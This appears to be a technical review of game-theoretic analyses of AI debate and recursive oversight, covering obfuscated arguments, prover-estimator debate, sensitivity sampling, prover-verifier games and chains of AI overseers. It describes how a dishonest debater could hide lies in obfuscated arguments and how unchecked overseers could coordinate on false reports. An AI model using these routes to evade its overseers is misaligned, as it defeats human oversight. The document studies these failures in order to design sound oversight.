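With *c* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5, Alice lies in 5% of debates, and the judge checks 20% of the reports, so the judge catches one lie in five. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge rejects every report without checking and Alice always lies because she gains nothing from honesty.

A designer who can commit the judge to a rule avoids both equilibria. If the judge must check slightly more than 20% of reports and accept the rest, Alice is strictly better off telling the truth. Treating the judge as a fixed rule therefore assumes that the judge will keep checking even after learning to expect honesty.

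### Slight doubts about the facts

Economists have studied similar problems in mechanisms that elicit facts known to the players but not to a court. The best-known designs come from John Moore and Rafael Repullo (1988) and rely on subgame perfection. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates them with a buyer and a seller who both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. The buyer is supposed to pay the true value.

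- The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low".
- After "low", the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge.
- After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine.
- If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer accepts, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than the 7 that the coin toss is worth. The seller then gets 15 instead of 10, and so gains by challenging a false "low". A buyer who lied would end up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, so the buyer tells the truth and gets 0. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than the 5 that the coin toss is worth. A challenge would then leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −4, so the seller accepts a true "low".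 The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore truthful.

Aghion and colleagues then replace exact knowledge with signals that are almost always right, the buyer's being much more reliable than the seller's. Suppose the two values are equally likely, the probability of a wrong signal is about 1%, and a seller with a high signal hears the buyer say "low". If buyers are always truthful, the two signals disagree and the probability that the good is worth only 10 is about 99.5%, so the seller doesn't challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal can say "low" and pay 10 instead of 14, so always telling the truth is not an equilibrium.

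Aghion and colleagues prove that even if players can randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches the original behaviour, in which buyers tell the truth and sellers challenge every false "low", as the errors become rarer. They leave open whether other randomised equilibria could still come close to the right prices.

With a different pattern of errors, there is also an equilibrium where the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would conclude that the seller had seen a low signal and that the good was worth 10. The buyer would then refuse to buy it for 6, and the seller would lose money on the challenge. This is a sequential equilibrium, and it exists however rare the errors are.

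The general theorem is about rules that are not *Maskin monotonic*. A rule is Maskin monotonic if an outcome it selects in one state is also selected in any other state where no player likes it less relative to the alternatives. The pricing rule fails this condition because it selects a sale at 10 for the low-value good but requires a price of 14 when the good is worth 14, even though neither player likes the sale at 10 any less in that state. Aghion and colleagues prove that if a mechanism with finitely many strategies implements a non-monotonic rule through subgame perfection, arbitrarily small uncertainty can create a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. This outcome comes from a Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes when everyone knows the facts, but a small doubt about the facts can make the beliefs that support it reasonable.

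Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, respond with a different, two-stage mechanism that uses simultaneous reports and can implement any rule that assigns one outcome to each state. They rely on *initial rationalizability*, which requires players to be rational and to trust each other's rationality at the start, but lets them revise their beliefs in any way after a surprise. This is close to the weaker assumption that Ben-Porath makes about the centipede game. They also prove that their mechanism still works with a little uncertainty about the facts.

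*Three Essays on Implementation Theory* (Sun, 2015) describes a mechanism with the same guarantee. It requires payments, which can be arbitrarily small, if players depart from the predicted behaviour. It also requires private values, meaning that one player's information does not affect how much another player values an outcome.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) instead questions the kind of uncertainty, arguing that people usually know their own preferences better than others do. This is a reasonable objection to the equilibrium where every buyer says "low", because the buyer's signal there is no better than the seller's. It doesn't answer the first example, which fails because the buyer knows more. Exact knowledge may not be enough either. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, reports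 that laboratory players often failed to tell the truth in Moore–Repullo mechanisms even when they had exact knowledge.

### What carries over to debate

Neither the theorem nor the reply by Chen and colleagues applies directly to a zero-sum debate. In their mechanisms, the players' choices reveal the facts because the players' preferences depend on those facts. For example, the buyer accepts the good for 6 if it is worth 14 and refuses if it is worth 10. A debater who only wants to win has the same preferences whatever the truth is, so debate depends on the judge's checks instead. A mechanism that used only the debaters' choices would run into the same problem as the judge who could check nothing.

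Opposed payoffs also keep slight uncertainty from changing the result of a debate much. Suppose all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and we move a probability of δ from some combinations of facts and signals to others. Alice's expected payoff for any pair of strategies then changes by at most 2δ, and so does the value of the game. A small δ therefore can't turn a debate that Alice would win into one she would probably lose. The sale, where the buyer and the seller can both lose money to the third party, lacks this protection.

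Alice's honesty is less secure, especially if Bob is fined for failed objections. With the earlier fine, Bob gets −2 after a failed objection, −1 if he concedes and 1 if he exposes a lie. Alice gets the negative of Bob's payoff, plus 0.1 if a lie succeeds. She knows whether her claim is true, but Bob has only a signal that is wrong 1% of the time.

If Alice always told the truth, Bob would attribute every bad signal to error and concede, and she could then gain by lying. As before, Bob objects only if his chance of success is above one third. In the only equilibrium, Alice lies in about 0.5% of debates, just often enough that one in three claims with a bad signal is false. Bob objects to only about 5% of the claims with a bad signal, and about 95% of Alice's lies succeed. As Bob's signal improves, Alice lies less often, but the share of her lies that succeed hardly changes.

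Without the fine, Bob risks nothing by objecting to every claim. Alice would lose if she lied, so she tells the truth. But Bob also objects to her true claims, as weak dominance predicts.

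## Stackelberg and dominant-strategy guarantees for debaters with limited computation

In the hundred-round debate about primes, Bob wins because he always knows which half of a false count is wrong. If he can't work this out, his winning strategy still exists in the game tree, and backward induction still predicts that he will use it, but he has no way to find it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

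*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong, because fast tests can recognise composite numbers without finding their factors. Alice then splits her claim into two, saying that the number has no factor between 2 and some value *X*, and none between *X* and its square root. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. If Alice keeps halving the range, Bob has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

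Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. They encountered the problem in experiments where people debated physics questions before human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they studied.

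They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split each of them again so that exactly one of the four resulting claims is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so Bob can't find out from her.

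Subgame perfection and weak dominance are defined over all of Bob's strategies, including those no computer could carry out. Once we remove those, Bob is playing the 99-step game from the previous section, where Alice's payoff was only 0.018 higher if she was honest than if she lied.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano show two partial honest arguments about physics, each with around 30 claims written out, which is less than half of the full argument. The debaters' probabilities for any one claim differ by at most about 4 percentage points, and the judge often has to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater can also say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere.

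Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time calculations, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is much less than the PSPACE theorem covers. Conclusions in MA have a proof short enough to write out in full and check, possibly using some randomness.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* studies how little human judgement is needed within this limit. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has *T* steps, an honest debater does work roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, while the human judge answers the same number of questions however long the argument is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power,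 because Bob can check every step himself.

Because human judgements vary, another version uses probabilities. The example task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. When Alice leaves one out, she states how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. In this version, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and a majority vote over about 130 debates raises this to 99%.

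The guarantee requires that small changes in human judgement don't change the result much. If the probabilities of the judges' answers shift by δ, the probability of the final result must shift by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. An AI system may find an answer through shortcuts that people can't follow, and an argument they can follow may be too long to produce. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately, because Bob has to recognise a wrong step before the judge sees it.

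### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice, the *prover*, leave most of the argument unwritten. Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw. Alice then chooses where to continue. With one level of sub-claims and a sensitivity limit of ρ = 4, the debate goes as follows.

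1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". The protocol draws an answer with that probability, and Alice earns 1/16 if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination and works out what it implies about the original claim, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns a quarter of this number minus Bob's first probability. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite, and if she said "about right", nothing.
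5. Alice picks a sub-claim and again says in which direction Bob's probability is wrong. The judge decides whether the sub-claim is true, and Alice earns the full difference between the verdict and Bob's probability if she got the direction right. She loses it if she got it wrong.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. With more levels, steps 2 to 4 repeat on the sub-claim Alice picks, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each time.

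Bob can beat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Suppose Alice makes one with *n* sub-claims, one of them false. Bob can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. This is consistent with his view that the original claim is false, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. She also earns nothing on average in step 5, because she doesn't know which sub-claim is false.

If Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could pick it, say that Bob's probability was too high, and earn almost 1. Bob must therefore know at least as much about the sub-claims as Alice can use against him.

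### Why Alice has to commit first

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses a best response. The leader picks the strategy that earns it the most given how the follower will respond. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for equilibria where Alice leads and Bob follows.

The order in which players commit wouldn't matter in a finite zero-sum game if both could randomise freely. Suppose Alice has already given a false total for a two-step sum. She must put the error in one of the steps, and Bob, who can't see them, picks one to check. If each chooses a step at random with equal probability, Bob catches her half the time, whoever commits first. But if they must choose without randomising, whoever chooses second always wins. If Alice commits first, Bob checks the step with the error, and if Bob commits first, Alice puts the error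 in the step he won't check.

The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs a suitable Bob for each Alice, but not a single Bob that works against all of them. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell his estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts the estimates in the direction she has revealed, until she can no longer tell the difference. The number of adjustments is limited, and each one uses Alice's own strategy, so the finished Bob needs only somewhat more computation than she does. If Alice then changed her strategy, she might be able to find new errors in his estimates, and the construction would have to start again.

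For a debate with *d* levels, if Alice answers a share *c* of the questions correctly, this Bob keeps her average payoff to at most

*c*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where η is a small number that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An honest Alice can guarantee at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on the questions where the conditions of the theorem hold. In the example with one level, she earns 0.0625 if she is always right and at most 0.05 + η if she is right 80% of the time.

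The bound holds only on average over the questions. Suppose a tenth of the questions in a group have the answer "no", neither debater can tell which ones, and Bob gives "yes" a probability of 90% on all of them. When Alice says "yes" to a question where the truth is "no", she earns as much in step 1 as she does for a correct "yes". She can't gain overall by exploiting Bob's errors, because she doesn't know where they are, but nobody can detect her mistake from her payoff on that question.

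The theorem has two other weaknesses. Nobody can carry out its construction, because the adjustments require the true answers at every stage. It also proves only that a small enough Bob exists, so training still has to find him. The existence of such a Bob is an improvement on the original debate, where Bob's refutation could take more computation than any computer has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times between updates to Alice, so that he stays close to a best response.

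The other weakness is the precision required. To guarantee that more than 95% of answers are correct in a debate with three levels and ρ = 4, the conditions on Alice's arguments can fail on at most about one question in 25,600, and each player's strategy must be within 1/25,600 of optimal. Bob's computation also grows with the number *n* of sub-claims, by a factor of *n*2<sup>3*n*</sup>, because he must give a probability for every combination of answers. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about 10 billion.

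### Stability and its correction

The strategy that lets Bob beat an obfuscated argument also works against some honest ones. Suppose Alice truthfully defends a claim with 99 sub-claims, all of which must be true. Bob says the claim is false because exactly one sub-claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent, and his estimate for each sub-claim is wrong by only 1/99. Alice therefore earns about 0.01 in total, much less than the 0.0625 she should get for honesty.

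To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every distribution over answers in which each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true is only 99-stable.

Stability lets Alice recover whatever Bob gains by giving false estimates. Suppose the true answer is "yes", Bob's first probability is too low by *x*, and his largest error on a sub-claim is *y*. Compared with facing an honest Bob, Alice loses *x*/16 in step 1, earns at least (*x* − 4*y*)/4 in step 4, and earns *y* in step 5. The total is at least

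−*x*/16 + (*x* − 4*y*)/4 + *y* = 3*x*/16.

The error *y* cancels out, so Bob can't gain by spreading his first error over the sub-claims. The cancellation requires the stakes to grow by a factor of ρ.

Only honest arguments need to be stable. If Alice makes an unstable false argument, Bob can still beat it. But if the only feasible arguments for a true answer are unstable, Alice can't reliably defend it, so the protocol remains sound but is no longer complete. The stability requirement might exclude many mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts, leaving debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

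The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The definition of stability now limits the marginal probability of an error in each sub-claim, taken alone, instead of the conditional probability of an error in one sub-claim given the answers to others.

Whether a limit applies to conditional or marginal probabilities matters when errors occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, which is true if a majority do. Bob says there is a 20% chance that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong, and that otherwise none are. Each paper then has only about a 5% chance of being wrong, but there is a 20% chance that the majority changes. If we learn that one paper is wrong, the chance for each of the others rises to about 25%. A 5% limit on conditional probabilities would exclude these estimates, while the same limit on marginal probabilities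 roughly allows them. The theorem has to cover them because Bob is free to give them.

### Sampling by sensitivity

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. With Jonah Brown-Cohen, they also designed a simpler protocol, in which Bob doesn't need to estimate anything about the sub-claims. Li and colleagues have him use only the structure of Alice's argument:

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Under a rule that everyone has agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, her answers must imply her answer to the original claim.
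2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. After *d* levels, the judge checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A set *B* of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1:

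Σ<sub>*i*∈*B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight with which he can do this. He then draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong before the majority changes. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers support the claim, the total is close to 4.

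| Alice's argument | Errors needed to change the conclusion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| majority vote, 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 |
| majority vote, 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| all 99 sub-claims must be true | 1 | 99 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

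The proof that Bob catches lies is short. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. Changing her answers on *B* would make all of them correct, and correct answers imply the true conclusion. That conclusion differs from hers, so *B* is a sensitive block, and its total weight is at least 1. The weight of all the sub-claims together is at most ρ, so Bob draws one from *B* with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend another false answer, and the same argument applies at the next level. After *d* levels, the judge sees a false answer with a probability of at least

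1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

With three levels and ρ = 4, a single run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises this to at least 99%, since (63/64)<sup>293</sup> is just under 0.01. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the full argument ends in 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 claims, and the judge has to check only 293 of them. With ρ = 50, which would allow a majority of 50 out of 99, Bob would need about 576,000 runs to reach 99%.

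Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here, because Bob doesn't need to know where the error is. As long as she has to defend her conclusion with answers that would still support it if a few of them were wrong, she can't defend a false conclusion with only a few lies.

These figures assume that the judge is always right about the last sub-claim. If the judge wrongly rejects a true answer 5% of the time, an honest Alice will almost certainly lose at least one of 293 runs, so one loss no longer proves that she lied. We would instead have to compare how often she loses, which is 5% of the time if she is honest and as little as 6.4% if she lies. Telling these rates apart with 99% reliability takes roughly 6,000 runs even if the judge's errors are independent, and repetition doesn't help if the judge always gets the same sub-claims wrong.

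Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of claims and can ask for the human verdict on any claim at the bottom. However the checker spreads *m* questions over these claims, there is some sensitive block that it looks at with a probability of at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If the true verdicts on that block were the opposite, the top-level answer would change and the checker would usually not notice. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

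*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, this is 63, compared with 293 runs of the protocol.

The bound applies if every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the claims at the bottom are different. It also treats human judgement as a black box that the checker can learn about only by asking. Bob could need fewer questions if he has a good idea of where Alice's argument is weak.

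### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that following their protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. This would be a stronger guarantee than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

For Alice, this is true on the questions the protocol is designed for. If she can find and defend an argument within the sensitivity limit, she always wins by being honest, so no other strategy does better. On other questions, she may do better by lying. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the limit is 4, and the judge can check each paper directly. If Alice reports the papers truthfully, the sensitivity is 50 and she loses at once. If she says that only 33 papers support the claim, which would make it false, she passes the sensitivity check. She has lied about 17 of the 66 papers she counts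 as unsupportive, so Bob catches her in 26% of single runs and she wins the other 74%. Repeating the protocol removes this advantage, but then she loses whether or not she lies.

In a single run, Bob's prescribed strategy of sampling a paper at random isn't dominant. Suppose Alice says that 66 papers support a claim and is lying about 17 of them. Random sampling wins with a probability of 17/66, or about 26%. If Bob knows that a particular paper is one of the 17, he can pick it and win for certain, so another strategy does better against the same opponent. Having the protocol make the random draw would remove this problem, but then Bob would have no choice left to analyse.

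The prescribed sampling is a security strategy. It guarantees Bob a minimum chance of winning against any lying Alice, and he can't guarantee more without knowledge of the sub-claims. This follows from a zero-sum game in which Alice chooses which sensitive block to lie about and Bob chooses which sub-claim to check. Under optimal play, Bob's chance of finding a lie is exactly one divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

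Repetition brings the guarantee close to dominance. After 293 runs, Bob catches a lying Alice with at least 99% probability, so no other strategy could improve his chances by more than one percentage point. In the version of doubly-efficient debate where judgements don't vary, no repetition is necessary, because Bob can check every step and an honest debater on the right side always wins.

The new protocol still has an advantage over prover-estimator debate. The same strategy for Bob works against every Alice, so it doesn't matter who commits first, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues add that dominant strategies are much easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria, but they give no experimental evidence. A lying Alice can win a single three-level run with probability up to 63/64, so training on single runs might give her only a weak reason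 to be honest. Bob has an incentive to stop sampling and follow his hunches. If the hunches are good, he catches more lies, but if he neglects part of the argument, Alice can move her lies there.

### When the judge is also a learner

The judge in these protocols is a fixed rule. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study games where the judge, called the *verifier*, is a player that learns how to judge. The only debater, the *prover*, tries to get the verifier to say "yes" whatever the truth is, while the verifier's reward depends on answering correctly. Anil and colleagues want the two to learn a complete and sound protocol, which lets provers establish every true claim and no false one.

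Whether the equilibria have this property depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies and on when they learn the question. A strategy here is a whole trained network, so the verifier can choose its strategy first even though the prover always speaks first. There are eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order of choices | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
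|---|---|---|---|
| verifier first, before the question is known (two orders) | yes | yes | nothing |
| both at once, before the question is known | no | yes | the verifier may ignore the prover |
| prover, then verifier, then the question | no | no | the prover makes its messages uninformative |
| verifier chooses after learning the question (four orders) | no | no | the verifier simply gives the right answer |

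If the verifier moves first and has a complete and sound protocol available, it commits to that protocol, because the prover's best response is then to send correct proofs for true claims. If both choose at once, neither can introduce such a protocol alone, and they can get stuck in a babbling equilibrium like the one in the debate with a judge who can't check anything.

If the prover leads, it anticipates that the verifier will learn to use any information in its messages. Helping the verifier recognise true claims would also help it recognise false ones, and the prover receives a large penalty when the verifier confidently says "no". The prover therefore prefers to leave the verifier uncertain.

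Prover-estimator debate reverses the order and makes the prover the leader. The two results are compatible because the leader in each case is the player with a strategy that works against every opponent. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can win against any estimator, while the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. In the prover-verifier game, the verifier needs a rule that no prover can exploit.

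Anil and colleagues also trained small networks. In one task, a verifier that could see only part of an image had to identify the colour of a plus sign, and the prover told it where to look. They trained the players with alternating updates, aiming for a Nash equilibrium because the Stackelberg equilibrium was harder to compute. They then froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for the most convincing messages. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected nearly all false ones. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every claim, true or false. Anil and colleagues report this last result as a precision of zero, but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have zero precision, so the figure must be the share of false claims it rejected.

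*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar theorem for a game with helpful and "sneaky" provers. A protocol is complete and sound if and only if it belongs to an equilibrium where the verifier leads. Both theorems assume that the verifier can reach a protocol with no errors.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, call a protocol valid if its error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. They prove that valid protocols no longer correspond to equilibria with the verifier as leader once we relax the restrictions in Anil and colleagues' model. Such an equilibrium may not be valid, and a valid protocol may not be an equilibrium.

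For example, suppose 90% of claims are false, and the best protocol available accepts every true claim but also accepts each false claim with 40% probability. This protocol is valid, but its verdict is wrong on 36% of claims on average. A verifier that rejects everything is wrong on only 10%. If the verifier's payoff depends on its average accuracy, it will commit to rejecting everything, and no true claim will be accepted. If its payoff depends on its error rate on the worst claim, it will prefer the protocol, because that rate is 40% under the protocol and 100% if it rejects everything. Hammond and Adam-Day likewise argue that safety-critical systems should ideally minimise the worst-case error, although machine learning usually minimises the average.

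In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a single prover over many rounds. With a computationally unbounded prover, this protocol reaches PSPACE, the same class as debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that debate still needs a second debater because the classical theorems about single provers fail when a calculation relies on a black box such as human judgement. Competition between two debaters can partly make up for this.

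*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless constructs single-prover protocols for calculations of this kind. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. When an argument meets the first condition, which is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, the judge may not need Bob.

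## Chains of overseers

A debate has two players with opposed interests. Other forms of recursive oversight put a separate AI system at each level, and the developer rewards each system according to what the next one reports. Each overseer then has to anticipate how the next will behave, so the length of the chain can affect what a solution concept predicts.

### A chain that ends in a human check

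The model below is an illustration built from the definitions, not a published result. An AI system has submitted work that contains an error. Three overseers know about the error, and each reports "flawed" or "sound" without seeing the other reports. Overseer 1 earns 1 if it agrees with overseer 2, overseer 2 earns 1 if it agrees with overseer 3, and overseer 3 earns 1 if it agrees with a human check, which is always right. An overseer who disagrees earns 0. Here all three overseers answer the same question, although in practice the human could check only a small part of it.

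Overseer 3 earns 1 for reporting "flawed" and 0 for reporting "sound", whatever the others do, so honesty is strictly dominant for overseer 3. The other two have no dominated report yet, because each does best by matching the next overseer's report. After we delete overseer 3's lie, overseer 2 earns 1 only by reporting "flawed", and after we delete overseer 2's lie, the same is true of overseer 1.

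| | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | flawed, sound | flawed, sound | flawed, sound |
| After round 1 | flawed, sound | flawed, sound | flawed |
| After round 2 | flawed, sound | flawed | flawed |
| After round 3 | flawed | flawed | flawed |

Iterated dominance takes *n* rounds to solve a chain of *n* overseers. Each round deletes only strictly dominated strategies, so the order of deletion doesn't matter and the honest outcome is also the only Nash equilibrium. A win-or-lose debate needs only one round, by Ewerhart's result. That result covers two players with opposed interests, so it doesn't apply to overseers in a chain, who want to agree with each other.

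In a chain of ten, overseer 1 is honest because it expects overseer 2 to be honest, which depends on what overseer 2 expects of overseer 3, and so on down the chain. This is demanding, since people in experiments seldom reason more than a few rounds ahead. But overseer 1 doesn't need to be certain that overseer 2 will be honest. If it thinks overseer 2 will tell the truth with probability *q*, honesty earns it *q* and lying earns 1 − *q*, so honesty is better whenever *q* is above one half. If it also gains *g* from calling flawed work sound, *q* has to be above (1 + *g*)/2.

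Honest mistakes weaken the incentive to be honest, but the effect does not keep growing as the chain gets longer. Suppose half of all submitted work is flawed and each overseer independently misjudges 10% of submissions. Overseer 3 agrees with the human 90% of the time if it reports its own judgement and 10% of the time if it reports the opposite. If overseer 2 is honest, it agrees with an honest overseer 3 when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. If overseer 2 lies, they agree 18% of the time. The advantage of honesty falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and then stays there however long the chain is, because each overseer has to agree only with its neighbour.

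### The same chain in sequence

Now suppose overseer 1 reports first and each later overseer sees all the earlier reports. Backward induction starts with overseer 3, who reports "flawed" whatever the others have reported. Overseer 2 foresees this and does the same, and so does overseer 1. The game has one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which everyone reports "flawed" after every sequence of earlier reports. The induction takes three steps. Elimination takes three rounds, but it now needs weak dominance because strategies can tie in sequential games.

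Nash equilibrium no longer guarantees honesty in this version. Suppose overseer 3 always reports "flawed" and overseer 2 plans to contradict whatever overseer 1 reports. Overseer 1 earns nothing either way, so it may as well report "sound". Overseer 2 then reports "flawed" and earns its point. No overseer gains by changing only its own strategy, yet the first report is false. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium, because if overseer 1 reported "flawed", overseer 2 would lose by contradicting it.

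The developer could reverse the order and have overseer 3 report first. The others would then see the report they have to agree with, and copying it would weakly dominate every other plan. One round of elimination is enough for a chain of any length, because no overseer has to trust another's reasoning. But an overseer that copies has no reason to read the work, so overseers 1 and 2 add nothing.

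Training the levels separately avoids this problem. The developer can train overseer 3 against the human check, freeze it, train overseer 2 against the frozen overseer 3, and continue up the chain. Each system then has to learn only from how the next one actually behaves. If each stage of training succeeds, this carries out the rounds of elimination one at a time.

### Without the human check

Suppose nobody can check overseer 3's report, so the developer pays it for agreeing with overseer 2. Each overseer earns 1 if all three report "flawed", but also if all three report "sound". In the second case, any overseer that switched alone would earn 0, so coordinated lying is an equilibrium.

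When the overseers report simultaneously, eliminating dominated strategies removes neither report, even under weak dominance. Each report is the only best reply to a neighbour who makes the same report, so neither can dominate the other. Swapping the labels "flawed" and "sound" would leave the payoffs unchanged, so no solution concept based only on payoffs could select the true report over the false one.

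Reporting in sequence doesn't help either. Overseer 3 copies overseer 2, so overseer 2 earns 1 whatever it reports. In some subgame perfect equilibria, all three report "sound". Iterated dominance eliminates only the plans in which overseer 3 sometimes contradicts overseer 2.

Occasional human checks may not be enough to restore honesty. Suppose the human checks overseer 3's report with probability *h*, and the developer pays overseer 3 one unit for agreeing with the human if there is a check and with overseer 2 otherwise. If the other two overseers are lying, overseer 3 earns *h* on average by telling the truth and 1 − *h* by joining them. Coordinated lying therefore survives whenever the human checks fewer than half the reports. If the human checks 5% of reports, the developer would have to pay more than 19 times as much for agreeing with the human as for agreeing with overseer 2 to make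 telling the truth more profitable.

A simpler remedy is to give no reward for unchecked reports. Overseer 3 then receives *h* on average if it is honest and nothing if it lies, so honesty is strictly dominant however rare the checks are. But the advantage is small. With checks on 5% of reports, an outside gain of 0.06 from lying would outweigh it.

### Arguments that never end

A debate may also have no point where checking stops. Debaters can answer each objection with another, and if the judge finds every one convincing, the result depends on who speaks last. Abram Demski and Rohin Shah argued over this problem in Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* and its comments.

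Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person why it is bad. He calls such an explanation a *defeater*. He then assumes that every bad argument also has a defeater, including bad arguments offered as defeaters.

In his version of debate, one of two AI systems makes a proposal, and the two then take turns responding. After each turn, the human judges the new statement as if nobody will refute it. A player earns 1 point for a convincing defeater of the previous statement and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. The player whose statement was defeated loses 2. Points accumulate, and the debate may stop at random after any turn.

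In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The person agrees. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The person agrees again, and the second system concedes. Both systems finish with −1, although both would have had 0 if the second had conceded immediately.

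The game isn't zero-sum because a defeat costs more than a victory earns. Suppose a player makes a false objection, the opponent always refutes it if the debate continues, and the debate stops first with probability *p*. If a defeat cost only 1, the false objection would earn

1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*

on average, which is better than conceding. With a cost of 2 it earns

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is worse than conceding if *p* is below one half. Players who expect honest opponents therefore do best to concede when they have no honest objection. Demski contrasted this with zero-sum debate, where a losing player has every reason to keep attacking.

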